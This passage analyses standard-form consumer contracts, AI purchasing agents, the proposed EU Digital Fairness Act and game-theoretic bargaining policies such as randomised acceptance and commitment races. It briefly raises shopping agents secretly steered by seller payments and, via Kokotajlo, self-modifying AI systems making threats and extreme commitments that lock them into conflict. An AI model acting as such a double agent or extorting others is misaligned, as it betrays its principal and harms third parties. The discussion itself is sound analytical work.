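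In 2022 the American Law Institute approved a Restatement of the Law of Consumer Contracts, which makes standard terms easy to adopt. The terms become part of the contract if the business gives reasonable notice of them and a reasonable opportunity to review them, and the consumer then agrees to the transaction, whether or not the consumer has read them. In exchange, the Restatement relies on courts to refuse unconscionable terms afterwards. Boyack (2026), in *Modern Consumer Contracting and Online Terms*, describes this "liberal formation approach" as far from the early scepticism about contracts of adhesion, and sees a mismatch between contract theory and how consumers actually make contracts.

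Marotta-Wurgler was one of the project's three reporters, alongside Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, so its drafters knew how few people read standard terms. With so few readers, it makes sense to rely mainly on courts to police the content. But a court can police only the terms that somebody challenges, and few customers will sue over a small loss.

These controls don't apply to the translation provider's price of 48, but they may apply to its other clauses. A family having its own documents translated could challenge a clause that let the provider double the price after the first month. But the company in the example isn't a consumer, so neither the Directive nor the consumer Restatement protects it, and American courts seldom find terms between businesses unconscionable.

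### A cruise ticket and a delivery app

Two supreme courts have reached opposite results on standard terms that required customers or workers to bring their claims far away.

The US Supreme Court case *Carnival Cruise Lines, Inc v. Shute* (1991) arose from a cruise that Eulala and Russel Shute booked through a travel agent in Washington State. Carnival sent them the tickets only after it received their money in Miami. A notice on the front of the tickets told them to read the contract on the last pages, which required passengers to bring any lawsuit in Florida. Eulala Shute slipped on a mat during a tour of the ship's galley and sued in Washington. The federal appeals court let her do so, partly because nobody had freely bargained for the clause.

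The Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two. Justice Blackmun thought it unrealistic to expect a cruise line to negotiate such a clause with each passenger, so the lack of bargaining didn't by itself make the clause unenforceable. He gave three reasons a reasonable clause of this kind could be acceptable: a cruise line carries people from many places and has a special interest in limiting where they can sue, naming the court in advance avoids disputes about where to sue, and passengers probably pay lower fares as a result. The Court still checked the clause for fundamental fairness and found no sign that Carnival had chosen Florida to discourage claims, since the company was headquartered there and many of its cruises left from there.

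The argument about fares is only partly convincing. The clause may save money by avoiding disputes over the right court, and passengers can share that gain. But it may also save money because injured passengers give up their claims, in which case the few who get hurt pay for everyone's lower fares. The Court had no figures to show which effect was larger.

The Shutes also could not have read the clause until after they had paid. The majority assumed that they could still have rejected the contract without penalty, because the Shutes had conceded that they had notice of the clause. Justice Stevens pointed out in dissent that the ticket terms denied refunds, so a passenger who read them and objected might have lost the fare. Richard Gantner, one of the critics Knapp lists, thought the Court should have held the clause "patently unreasonable, unenforceable and unconscionable".

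The clause in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020) was much harsher. David Heller delivered food in Toronto for UberEats and earned roughly C$400 to C$600 a week. To start work, he had to click to agree to a long contract that he could only accept or reject (*Case in Brief*, 2020). The contract sent all disputes to mediation and then arbitration in the Netherlands. It didn't mention that starting the process cost US$14,500 in fees, which was most of what he earned in a year. Heller sued in Ontario, claiming that drivers were employees entitled to benefits such as a minimum wage, and Uber asked the court to halt the case.

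The majority held the clause unconscionable. Girgis (2020) explains that Canadian law requires two things for unconscionability: unequal bargaining power and an improvident bargain, meaning one that unduly benefits the stronger party or unduly harms the weaker. The unfairness need not be gross, and the court judges it as of when the parties made the contract. Heller had no power to negotiate, knew far less than Uber about arbitration, and could not learn the fee from the contract. The fee was also far out of proportion to any award he could expect.

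The other two judges disagreed with this reasoning. Justice Brown thought unconscionability was the wrong ground, but he still found the clause invalid because it denied Heller access to justice. Justice Côté would have held Heller to arbitration, provided Uber advanced the money to begin it. *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2021), a Harvard Law Review comment, describes the outcome as predictable because of the upfront cost.

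The Canadian majority recognised that standard forms are often useful. The two decisions differ mainly because the Shutes could still sue in Florida at ordinary cost, although doing so would have been a burden, while Uber's clause made nearly every driver's claim too expensive to bring, whatever its merits. Fixing the place for lawsuits can save both sides money, but a fee larger than the claim saves money only for the company facing the claim.

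### When the customer's agent reads everything

An AI agent removes the practical obstacle that Bakos and colleagues identified. In *Terminators*, Mridul, Kang and Seneviratne (2025) built a system that used GPT-4o to extract the terms from OpenAI's terms of service, verify them, and plan how to hold the company to them. Current models can do this routinely, and they can follow up on what they find. An agent reading Heller's contract could have looked up the arbitration fees and told him that bringing any claim would cost US$14,500.

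FBT Gibbons' *Contracting by Agent* points out that a person may deal only with the agent's own interface while the terms that matter most come from the merchant or the payment company. A thorough agent would have to read all the parties' terms and work out which apply when they conflict.

If an agent reads a harsh clause and accepts the contract without mentioning the clause to its principal, the principal may be unable to claim surprise. Ordinary agency law generally treats a principal as knowing whatever a human agent learned while doing the job. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so courts would have to extend this rule by analogy. Whether the agent's acceptance binds the principal at all is a separate question. According to Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur*, it is unclear whether a retailer that shows its terms to an AI agent has disclosed them to the consumer.

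If American courts do treat the agent's knowledge as the principal's, the argument that a term came as a surprise becomes very weak. Courts already hold people to terms they could have read but didn't. Judges have softened this rule for people they know don't read, but they may see less reason to do so for someone whose software read the whole document. The principal could still argue that there was no meaningful choice, because reading a clause doesn't give anyone the power to change it. If every seller uses the same clause, the agent can only confirm that it can't be avoided. FBT Gibbons expects AI agents to make disputes over procedural unconscionability more acute.

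European consumers would keep more of their protection, because the Directive depends on whether they could influence a term, not on whether they read it. In *Costea* (2015), the Court of Justice held that a lawyer who borrowed money for private purposes was still a consumer, despite being able to understand the contract. Using expert software should not disqualify a consumer either. But the Directive excludes individually negotiated terms, so if the two sides' agents negotiate a clause and the consumer's agent wins a small improvement, the consumer could lose the right to challenge what remains. The seller would have to prove that real negotiation took place, and a few automated messages about a clause the seller never intended to change should not be enough.

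Busch (2025) argues that AI agents challenge EU consumer law, which assumes that humans make the decisions. In *AI Agents as Enablers of Personalized Law* (2026), he considers addressing disclosures to the agents rather than to consumers. He also co-led work on the model rules for "digital assistants" in consumer contracts that the European Law Institute adopted in April 2025.

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices but leave its directive on contract terms in force. According to Dolejš (2026), in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, businesses that offer consumers a purchasing agent would have to let them choose whether to confirm every contract, only some kinds (such as those above a maximum price), or none. When the agent asks for approval, it would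 first have to give basic information, including the price and the seller's identity.

This would produce something close to Llewellyn's blanket assent. The consumer would approve the price and a few other essentials, and the agent would accept the other terms. Unlike Llewellyn's consumer, the agent would have examined those terms and could have refused them.

The proposal also puts few limits on prices. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would prohibit personalised prices based on profiling only where they are likely to cause harm and the seller knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. But it would ban website designs that falsely suggest the highlighted option is the only one, a common way to fake a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on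 the proposal.

### Will sellers compete on their terms?

If a $2 clause becomes unprofitable when one customer in eleven refuses it, AI agents could produce enough refusals, which human readers never did. This could happen quickly because many people use the same few models. When a popular agent rejects a clause by default, the seller loses thousands of customers at once, as if they had agreed to refuse together. Their combined refusal is effective where a single buyer's would be pointless, and people who still accept terms without reading them benefit too.

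This holds only if sellers offer everyone the same contract. A seller that can recognise an AI agent could offer it a fair contract and keep the harsh one for humans. The protection would then go to customers with agents, who need it least because their agents can already read the contract for them. Sellers may also raise their prices to make up for dropping a harsh clause. That would not be a failure of competition, but some customers would have preferred the lower price to the protection.

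The agent also has to serve its user. A company that provides shopping agents could take payments from sellers and steer its users towards them. Dolejš reports that Busch sees the proposed EU duty to give information as a way to stop AI agents from becoming "double agents". Pasquale and Carter (2025), in *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, also treat biased agents as a danger, and they don't want consumers' agents to replace public rules on data protection. That caution seems right for contract terms generally. If every seller uses a clause, a loyal agent can report it but can't avoid it, and only a court or a legislature can remove it.

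Much depends on how agents use the terms they read. Marotta-Wurgler's shoppers read the licence and bought anyway. An agent that compares every clause but ranks sellers by price alone would do the same, and it would make matters worse by rewarding sellers that cut the price and recover the money through the small print. Its principal might even be worse off than someone who never read the contract, because the principal could no longer argue that the terms were a surprise and would have gained nothing from the agent's reading.

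To avoid this, the agent has to estimate what the clauses would cost the company and add that to the price. Suppose the translation provider charges 48 and accepts full liability for mistakes, while a rival charges 47 and accepts none. If there is a 5% chance of a mistake that would cost the company 60, the rival's clause adds an expected cost of 3, for a total of 50. The agent should buy at 48, even though neither provider will negotiate its terms.

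## Policies for answering a committed demand

An agent that compares whole contracts can calculate what each offer is worth to its principal, but it still needs a policy for offers that are worth accepting but leave most of the surplus to the other side. In the translation example, the work costs the provider 40 and is worth 50 to the company, so the surplus is 10. Prices of 45, 46, 48 and 49 give the provider 5, 6, 8 and 9 of it. For now, we assume that 5 each is fair.

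The company's agent could follow any of four policies:

- accept every price that beats its reservation value, here anything below 50
- refuse every price that leaves it less than a threshold of 5
- use randomised acceptance, which means accepting an unfair demand only with a probability low enough that making it doesn't pay
- refuse an unfair price only if the provider committed itself in order to extract more

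The table gives the provider's gain followed by the company's.

| Policy | Demand of 5 | Demand of 6 | Demand of 8 | Demand of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 5 / 5 | 6 / 4 | 8 / 2 | 9 / 1 |
| Threshold of 5 | 5 / 5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Randomised acceptance (average) | 5 / 5 | just under 5 / 3.33 | just under 5 / 1.25 | just under 5 / 0.56 |
| Refuse only extraction: provider meant to extract | 5 / 5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
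| Refuse only extraction: demand has another origin | 5 / 5 | 6 / 4 | 8 / 2 | 9 / 1 |

As in the ultimatum game, a provider that knows the agent accepts everything will ask for 9. If the agent uses a threshold or randomised acceptance instead, the provider earns most by asking for 5. The threshold and randomised policies give different results only when the provider asks for more than 5 anyway, because it made a mistake, has a different idea of fairness, or can't adjust.

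Yudkowsky justifies refusal with logical decision theory, in which an agent considers how its predictable answers influence the offers it gets, as well as what it would gain from the current offer. But if both sides reason this way, each can try to make the other adapt. He concedes that nobody has derived a formal solution and offers randomised acceptance as an informal one.

### How randomised acceptance works

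If the provider demands d and the agent accepts with probability p, the provider expects to get p × d. An unfair demand therefore earns the provider less than its fair share, F, if p < F/d. When F is 5 out of a total of 10, the agent accepts a demand of 6 just under five times in six, so the provider expects slightly less than 5 and the company expects about 4 × 5/6, or 3.33. The agent accepts a demand of 8 just under five times in eight, which leaves the company about 2 × 5/8, or 1.25.

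The probability of accepting has to be slightly below F/d. At exactly F/d, the provider would expect 5 whatever it demanded, so it would have no reason to demand 5 rather than 9, even though a demand of 9 would leave the company with almost nothing. Yudkowsky suggests p = (F/d)^1.01, which gives the provider an expected payoff of about 4.99 from a demand of 6 and 4.97 from a demand of 9.

That small penalty may not deter high demands if other buyers accept them more often. In Yudkowsky's example, an agent accepts a demand of 7 70% of the time, so the provider expects 4.90. But if more than one buyer in 14 is a "dove" that accepts this demand 90% of the time, a provider that can't tell the buyers apart does better by asking for 7. With the 1.01 formula, about one dove in 78 buyers would be enough.

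An agent has to refuse more often when some other buyers accept every demand. If a share s of buyers do so, the rest have to keep their acceptance probability p below (F − sd)/((1 − s)d). With one such buyer in ten, the limit for a demand of 8 falls from 62.5% to about 58%. If more than 62.5% of buyers accept every demand, a demand of 8 is worth making even if all the others refuse it.

In the ultimatum experiments, people refused low offers more often than the formula requires. Yudkowsky thinks doves could explain this. However, he also reports acceptance rates for people who do well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures resistance to tempting wrong answers. They accept $4 out of $10 about 92% of the time, so a proposer earns an average of $5.52 by offering them $4, but only $4.95 by offering $5.

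Randomised acceptance penalises high demands only mildly because the other side may sincerely disagree about what is fair. Suppose the provider believes its investment in training translators entitles it to 6. With a threshold of 5, the two sides would never reach a deal, even if they disagreed by only a hundredth. With randomised acceptance, they reach one about five times in six. The agent doesn't have to judge whether the provider is greedy or sincere, because either way the provider gets no more than 5 on average.

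An earlier version of the idea, in Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), did not use randomisation. It proposed accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also ends up with less than its fair share. His example is a repeated game in which full cooperation gives each side 12 and no cooperation gives each side 8. If the other side thinks that 11 for you and 13 for itself is fair, accepting would reward it for a skewed idea of fairness. A bargain of 10 for you and 11 for the other side would not, and both sides would still get more than 8. *Cooperative Oracles* later formalised this approach by giving each player its own set of outcomes it considers fair.

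The company could do something similar by buying less. If costs and benefits rise in proportion to the amount of work, it could buy just under five-eighths of the month's work at the rate the provider demands. The provider would earn slightly less than 5 and the company about 1.25, the same as the averages under randomised acceptance but without the risk of getting no translation. This works only if the provider allows smaller orders and can't sell the rest of the month to someone else.

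Both methods waste part of the surplus. At a demand of 8, the two sides together get an average of 6.25 out of 10. In a comment on the 2013 post, Stuart Armstrong proposed a less wasteful rule, under which each side gets what the other considers its fair share. If the company thinks the provider deserves 5 and the provider thinks the company deserves 4, they get those amounts, for a total of 9. But the provider gets 5 no matter how little it assigns to the company. Other commenters objected that a slightly spiteful provider would assign the company nothing, and the small penalty in Yudkowsky's version prevents this.

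### Demands that refusal can't change

Some counterparts, called "rocks" in these debates, would make the same demand whatever the agent's policy was. Refusing can't deter them, so it only loses value.

A landlord who tells a tenant to pay or leave is giving what Elhauge would call an uncontrived warning. The landlord would evict a tenant who doesn't pay in order to let the flat to someone else, whether or not evictions frighten other tenants into paying. A tenant who had resolved never to give in to threats would lose the flat by treating this warning as a threat.

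Randomised acceptance also works in this case if the tenant measures the surplus correctly. If another tenant would pay the same rent, the landlord gains almost nothing by keeping this one. The landlord is therefore demanding close to 0 rather than 8 or 9, and the tenant should accept.

Rocks are difficult to handle when their terms take most of the surplus. If a regulator sets the price of translation at 48, the provider gains 8, but it didn't choose the price and can't change it. An agent that randomises acceptance would turn down three in eight such deals and gain nothing by it. An agent that refuses only extraction avoids this loss, but it gives providers a reason to pretend that they can't change their prices.

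Yudkowsky distinguishes a robot built to demand $9 from a field with a poor harvest. If agents gave in to such robots, building them would be profitable, so he would concede the $9 at most 55% of the time. The same reasoning applies to a provider that sends an AI agent with no authority to bargain. The AI agent can't respond to incentives, but the provider that wrote its mandate can, and refusal is meant to discourage providers from writing such mandates.

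That works only if whoever made the choice foresaw the refusal. Suppose the provider locked its price at 48 last year, when nearly all its customers were people who paid without arguing. It did so to extract more, but it knew nothing about this agent's policy, so no policy the agent adopted could have stopped it. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a LessWrong post, describes a similar case in which a proposer chose a demand before learning who the responder would be.

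Whether refusing is worthwhile therefore depends on how common such providers are. Suppose a share x of providers are inflexible and always ask for 8, while the rest ask for 8 only if that earns them more than asking for 5. An agent that accepts everything gets 2 from each provider. An agent with a threshold gets an average of 5(1 − x), which is more than 2 if x is below 60%. An agent that randomises acceptance gets an average of 5(1 − x) + 1.25x, which is more than 2 if x is below 80%. If the unfair demand is 6 instead of 8, these limits fall to 20% and 60%. Randomised acceptance remains worthwhile at a much higher share of inflexible providers than a threshold does, especially when the demand is only slightly unfair.

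If the agent can tell the two kinds of provider apart, it does better still, because it gets 2 from each rock and 5 from each of the others. It doesn't have to be very good at this. A provider that falsely claims its price comes from a regulator earns 8 if the agent believes it and nothing otherwise, so lying is profitable only if it succeeds more than five times in eight. An agent that detects just four lies in ten makes this lie unprofitable, as long as the provider can't fall back on a fair offer. Without any evidence about a demand's origin, the agent has to refuse at random, but some evidence lets it refuse suspicious demands more often than plausible ones.

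Refusal also becomes riskier when the other side threatens more than the loss of the deal. Suppose again that the translation provider also hosts the company's website and will shut it down if the company refuses to pay 48. Carrying out the threat would cost the provider c = 10 and the company 40. Each refusal now hurts the provider more, so the agent can give in more often, and the limit on acceptance rises to p < (F + c)/(d + c), here 15/18 or five in six. But against a rock, the company would lose an average of 5, since the one refusal in six costs it 40. Randomised acceptance therefore beats always giving in only if fewer than 30% of such providers are rocks, and always refusing beats always giving in only if fewer than about 7% are.

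*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), another LessWrong post, describes a game where either player can press a button that lowers both players' payoffs by 100. Yudkowsky had argued that an agent facing such a threat should be at least as hard to extort as a rock, since nobody has a reason to threaten a rock. The post replies that an extorter might punish rocks too, to show its other victims that ignoring its threats won't protect them. A commenter calculated that, under their assumed payoffs, refusing is the better policy unless more than 7.27% of extorters would punish even a rock, and doubted that so many would. Nobody in the discussion had data on the actual percentage, and when an agent can lose 100 by refusing, the best policy depends almost entirely on it.

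### When the arithmetic fails

The calculation assumes the surplus is known, but an agent often has to guess the provider's costs. At a price of 48, the agent should accept at most 62.5% of the time if the work costs the provider 40, and at most 75% if it costs 44. If it costs 46, the provider is taking exactly half the surplus and the agent should always accept. An agent that wrongly assumed a cost of 40 would reject three in eight of these fair offers.

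Providers therefore have a reason to exaggerate their costs. Yudkowsky mentions a proof by Armstrong that no bargaining rule can both capture the whole surplus and leave the parties no reason to lie about what they want. Randomised acceptance gives up part of the surplus to stop people gaining from a false idea of fairness, but a provider can still gain by misstating its costs if the agent believes the false figure.

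The formula doesn't determine the fair share either. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* asked why a responder who can announce any rule should settle for half, and suggested accepting with a probability equal to the square of the share on offer. Another commenter calculated that a proposer would then offer two-thirds, which the responder would accept only four times in nine, averaging less than $3 out of $10. A better rule would get the responder more than half. If the agent set F at 1 instead of 5, a provider that simply maximized its payoff against the resulting rule would end up with 1.

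An agent that tries this may meet a provider with the same kind of policy. If the buyer insists on 9, the provider can offer 9 just under five times in nine and otherwise make an offer the buyer will refuse. The buyer then averages slightly less than 5 and would have done better by asking for 5. Neither side gains by exaggerating, but only if both started from roughly the same idea of fairness.

Human behaviour offers a rough check on that idea. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) cites evidence that people are more likely to refuse offers lower than those they would have made. An agent could likewise ask whether it would demand 8 if it were selling. This guards against a double standard, though two consistent agents can still disagree.

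DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, challenges the assumption that the other side will respond to the agent's policy. He considers the proposal that AI systems should commit to fair demands and refuse unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness. He thinks this solves the problem only if nearly all capable bargainers do the same, or if the others choose the best response to whatever policy the agent adopts. But the agent won't adapt its policy to the provider's demand, because that would invite exploitation. The provider may refuse to adapt to the agent for the same reason, which is how a race to commit can begin.

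This objection is strong against treating randomised acceptance as a complete solution, but weaker against using it in ordinary commerce, where a seller that loses three deals in eight will usually notice and has a reason to change its price. But a company that buys only once bears the loss from refusing, while the seller's later customers get the benefit. Refusal makes more sense for a company that buys often, or for an agent that follows one policy on behalf of many principals.

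The provider also has to know the policy before committing, and believe it. *Probabilistic Negotiation* gives a first-person account of trying this before a pay review. The writer told their boss how likely they were to stay at the company after each possible rating: 100% for the top rating, 90% for an average one, 70% for a below-average one, and 50% if the company put them on a performance improvement plan. They got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die, and stayed. The account shows that someone can use the method without causing offence, at least in a team that works on financial risk, but not that it improved the rating. A commenter warned that it would damage trust in most workplaces.

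Another weakness is that the author rolled the die in private. When the roll requires a refusal, the company would still gain 2 by accepting, so an agent that can ignore the roll has a reason to. A provider that expects this will treat the policy as a bluff. Software can make the roll harder to ignore. For example, the agent could publish a cryptographic hash of a secret number, the provider could then supply its own number, and the two numbers combined would decide the answer. The provider could check afterwards that the agent hadn't changed its number.

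*Randomization of threats and promises* (Schelling, 1959) explains that randomising in a purely competitive game keeps an opponent from predicting the next move. An agent that randomises its response to a committed demand instead wants the provider to know the exact odds and to be unsure only of the result.

Finally, the refusal has to end the negotiation. If the provider can ask for 8, get a refusal, and then return with a fair offer, it expects 8 × 5/8 from the first attempt and 5 × 3/8 from the second. That is almost 7 in total, more than the 5 it would get by opening with the fair offer. An agent that expects a second offer should refuse the first outright or make a counteroffer, and should randomize only when the offer is final.

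### Is refusal itself a threat?

A buyer that announces "offer me at least 5 or we both get nothing" seems to be making a threat. Refusing an offer of 2 would hurt both sides, and the buyer gains from the announcement only if the seller gives in. The refusal is also contrived by Elhauge's test. The seller may reasonably ask why it should yield, especially to an agent that claims it never gives in to threats.

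A commenter on a review of *Planecrash*, a web novel co-written by Yudkowsky that presents randomised acceptance, says that resisting a threat means making sure the other side doesn't get more than its fair share. A seller that follows this rule has no reason to resist a buyer that insists on 5, because it would have agreed to 5 anyway. It can use the same rule to resist a buyer that insists on 9, which is more than the buyer's fair share.

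This reply is sound only if the two sides share an idea of fairness. If they don't, each will see its own refusals as defence and the other's as threats, and the payoffs don't show which is right. An agent that uses randomised acceptance therefore can't claim it never gives in to threats. It gives in to a demand of 8 more than half the time, and only ensures that the demander doesn't profit from it on average.

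Withholding a deal still differs from doing damage. Another commenter on the review imagines a silk merchant who meets a series of highwaymen, each able to burn all the silk. If the merchant treats the unburnt silk as a surplus to divide equally, only an eighth of it will be left after three highwaymen. But the merchant would have had all the silk without the highwaymen, so the highwaymen's fair share is nothing, and F/d is 0 whatever they demand. A company that refuses to pay 48 only leaves the provider where it would have been if the two had never met.

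## Commitment races

In most of the examples so far, the provider committed itself. The company could also commit, by sending an agent that can't pay more than 45. If that agent meets a provider locked at 48, they can't make a deal. Each side would have gained if the other had learned of its limit in time to adjust. In a commitment race, each party gains by committing before the other, and so commits too early.

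Schelling had already warned of such clashes. Later economists asked when rational bargainers would risk them, and found that the answer depends largely on how reliable the commitments are.

### When both sides may be locked in

Vincent Crawford published the first formal model in 1982. Dutta (2011) analyzes a simplified version in *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*. Two parties state their demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each privately learns whether it can still back down. With probability q it can't, and otherwise it can back down without penalty. Each then either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer. If both accept, they settle halfway between their demands, and if both stick, they get nothing. A company that has locked its agent's instructions could be in this position if it doesn't know whether head office will override them when talks stall.

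Suppose q is 20%. In one equilibrium the provider demands 46 and the company insists on 44, so each claims 6 of the surplus of 10. In 64% of cases both can back down, and they settle at 45. In 32% only one of them can, and the other gets its price. In the remaining 4% neither can, and the deal fails. On average, each side gets 4.8 of the surplus.

They would each gain 5 on average if both asked for 45, but that isn't stable, because the provider could demand 46 instead and average 5.28. It would gain 6 if only the provider was locked in, 5.5 if neither side was, and 5 if only the company was. The company has the same incentive to demand more. Dutta shows that when q is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of breakdown.

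When locks usually hold, an agreed split can be stable, because a party that asks for more runs a large risk that neither side can back down. That outcome isn't guaranteed, because at q = 60% there is also an equilibrium in which each side claims 8 and the deal fails 36% of the time.

These failures depend partly on the assumption that backing down costs either nothing or more than the whole surplus. Dutta also considers costs anywhere in between, which both sides learn almost exactly before deciding whether to give way. Suppose backing down would cost either side 3, the provider has claimed 8, and the company has claimed 5. By giving way, the company would get 2 at a cost of 3, so it prefers no deal. The provider would get 5 at a cost of 3, so it gives way. The greedier side gives way because its claim leaves the other too little to be worth accepting. If both sides face the same cost, this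 effect rules out breakdown entirely. If their costs vary independently, it rules out breakdown when high costs are likely enough.

Visible penalties may therefore be safer than hidden ones, but they favour whoever can post the larger penalty. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, studies penalties that both sides know from the start and that grow with the size of the concession. The parties reach a deal, but if the company would pay 10 for each unit it conceded and the provider would pay 20, the provider gets between 6.45 and 6.77 of the 10 units being divided. Each side would therefore want a larger penalty than the other's.

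Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a bleaker result in 2008. In their model, each party can wait or pay a small cost to attempt a commitment. An attempt succeeds with the same probability q however much the party demands, and a party whose attempt fails has to compromise. Suppose two uncommitted parties would split a surplus of 10 equally, and the provider tries to claim all of it. If the company waits, it gets 5 when the provider fails and nothing otherwise, an average of 5(1 − q). If the company also tries to claim everything, it averages 5(1 − q²), minus the cost of trying. At q = 90%, the company averages 0.5 by waiting and 0.95, before that cost, by trying. So both sides try, and 81% of the time both succeed and get nothing.

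If commitments never fail, the company gains nothing by attempting one against a provider that claims everything, so it may as well save the cost. One side can then take the whole surplus without a fight. Conflict becomes unavoidable only when commitments are slightly unreliable, because each side then has some hope that the other's will fail. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, a working paper by Miettinen and Perea (2010), points out that this result also requires that the parties can attempt commitments only before the talks begin.

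Dutta questions whether a failed commitment would force a party to compromise. A provider that was free to back down but expected the company to give way would still insist on its price. If a party must choose at that stage whether to hold to its demand, the size of the demand can matter again, and claiming everything may no longer be advantageous.

People do much better than this model predicts when their commitments are certain to hold. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) report an experiment in which 288 people divided €12 in an ultimatum game with a new partner in each of 16 rounds. In one version, both players could first bind themselves to a minimum share. Nearly all of them came to choose €5 or €6, and by the later rounds almost every pair reached a deal, while refusals stayed common in the ordinary ultimatum game. When only the responder could commit,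 a purely selfish responder should have claimed €10, but nobody did, and most claimed about half. The experiment provides little evidence about unreliable commitments, but it suggests that mutual commitment is fairly safe when both sides see the same split as the obvious one.

Many real commitments rarely hold. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* gives the example of Alexis Tsipras, the Greek prime minister, who said in May 2015 that there was no chance of backing down on pensions and labour issues in talks with Greece's creditors. In July he signed a preliminary agreement that included pension cuts. In Tatur's model, parties with such weak commitments open with slightly incompatible demands and almost always compromise.

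Even these weak commitments affect the price, because a party's share depends on how often its commitments hold relative to the other side's. If the provider's lock holds 3% of the time and the company's holds 1%, the provider gets about three quarters of the surplus, assuming both care only about money and haggle equally well. An agent's principal can therefore gain from making its commitments slightly more reliable, even if they still usually fail.

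### Imitating a stubborn bargainer

A party can also profit by pretending to be stubborn. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, assume that each side has a small chance of being obstinate, meaning it always demands the same share and refuses anything less. A flexible party can imitate an obstinate one, but if it softens its demand, it reveals that it is flexible and then has to accept the other's demand. Bargaining becomes a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in while delay makes the deal less valuable.

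Suppose parties 1 and 2 demand fractions a₁ and a₂ of the surplus, with a₁ + a₂ > 1, and delay reduces the deal's value for party 2 at rate r₂. Party 2 can get 1 − a₁ immediately by giving in. If it waits, it loses r₂(1 − a₁) per unit of time, but it gains a₁ + a₂ − 1 if party 1 gives in first. Party 2 is indifferent between waiting and giving in when party 1 gives in at the rate r₂(1 − a₁)/(a₁ + a₂ − 1).

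Suppose both sides claim 6 of 10, and the deal loses 10% of its value to each of them with every week of delay. A flexible party then has to give in often enough that the other side has an 18% chance of receiving a concession in the first week. If each side has a 1% chance of being obstinate, the standoff can last 23 weeks, by which time only obstinate parties are still holding out. A flexible party averages 4, the same as it would get by giving in immediately. The deal fails for good only if both sides are obstinate, which happens once in 10,000 cases.

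The company would do better by demanding less. If it claims 5 while the provider still claims 6, the provider gives in immediately about 60% of the time, and the company's average rises to 4.6. Delay now hurts the provider more than the company, because the provider is putting off a gain of 5 and the company only 4.

When the parties can imitate a wide range of demands, Abreu and Gul find that delay disappears as obstinate types become very rare. The shares then depend on patience, so a party that loses half as much from delay as the other gets two thirds. *Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2015) reports laboratory experiments based on this model, in which people did imitate the obstinate types. *'Take it or Leave it' Offers* presents a related model in which one party can also threaten to leave for good. That threat removes the delay but shifts bargaining power to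 the side that can set the deadline.

AI agents with fixed mandates are obstinate in this sense. As they become more common, a flexible agent can more easily pass for one. The losses from delay that matter in the model are the principal's, because the software loses almost nothing by waiting while the principal still needs the translation.

### Committing before thinking

These economic models use a fixed assumption about how much the parties understand about bargaining when they commit. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that also have to decide how long to think before committing. He is concerned with advanced AI systems that can modify themselves.

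The argument begins with agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their options arose. Unless it has a strong enough reputation to protect, such an agent gives in when it learns of a credible commitment, because giving in is its best remaining option. It will also threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating.

When two of these agents meet, each therefore gains by committing first, provided the other learns of the commitment before making its own. Each also has a reason to commit before learning about the other, since it would adapt to whatever it learned. But taking time to learn and think would help an agent avoid a bad commitment. Kokotajlo concludes that such agents will commit earlier than is good for them as a group, and that some of their commitments will clash.

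Which commitment comes "first" depends on which commitments each agent knows about when it makes its own, not on clock time. Suppose the provider locks its price at 48 on Monday, and on Tuesday the company, without having looked, binds its agent to pay at most 45. The provider committed earlier, but its lock had no influence on the company. Now suppose the provider could predict on Monday that the company would set a limit of 45 whatever happened. The provider would have chosen 45, so the company's commitment would have come first even though it was made a day later.

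Kokotajlo thinks the pressure to commit early is greatest when agents can predict each other's reasoning without any contact. Other agents may then respond to an agent's thoughts before it has finished thinking. An agent in this position also has a reason to become "updateless", which means following the policy it would have chosen before learning its situation. That amounts to making many commitments at once, including some for situations it hasn't yet thought about. Kokotajlo says he resolved to become updateless when he first heard of it, and is now glad that he couldn't bind himself.

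One objection is that devastating threats and destructive fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that an AI system could make an extreme commitment just by changing its code, that others could verify it more easily than a human promise, and that some systems might be hard to retaliate against. He adds that AI systems might care less about reputation if they didn't expect to meet many other powerful agents. He presents this as a serious possibility and says he isn't certain it is a big problem.

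### Two ideas of fairness

Two agents can end up in conflict even if neither wants more than it thinks is fair. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each commit early to resisting and heavily punishing anyone who bullies them. One thinks that asking for more than the Nash bargaining solution is bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

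The Nash solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get from any acceptable deal. If the parties are only dividing money and value it at face value, both solutions give an equal split, which is a price of 45 in the translation example. The two solutions can differ when a deal covers several things that the parties value differently.

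Suppose the best possible deals lie on the curve u₂ = 1 − u₁², where u₁ and u₂ are the parties' gains, and both parties gain zero if they fail to agree. Each party could gain at most 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires equal gains. Setting u₁ = 1 − u₁² gives 0.618 each. The Nash solution maximises u₁(1 − u₁²), so 3u₁² = 1, and the first party gains 0.577 and the second 0.667.

| Outcome | First party | Second party | Possible? |
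|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 0.618 | 0.618 | Yes |
| Nash solution | 0.577 | 0.667 | Yes |
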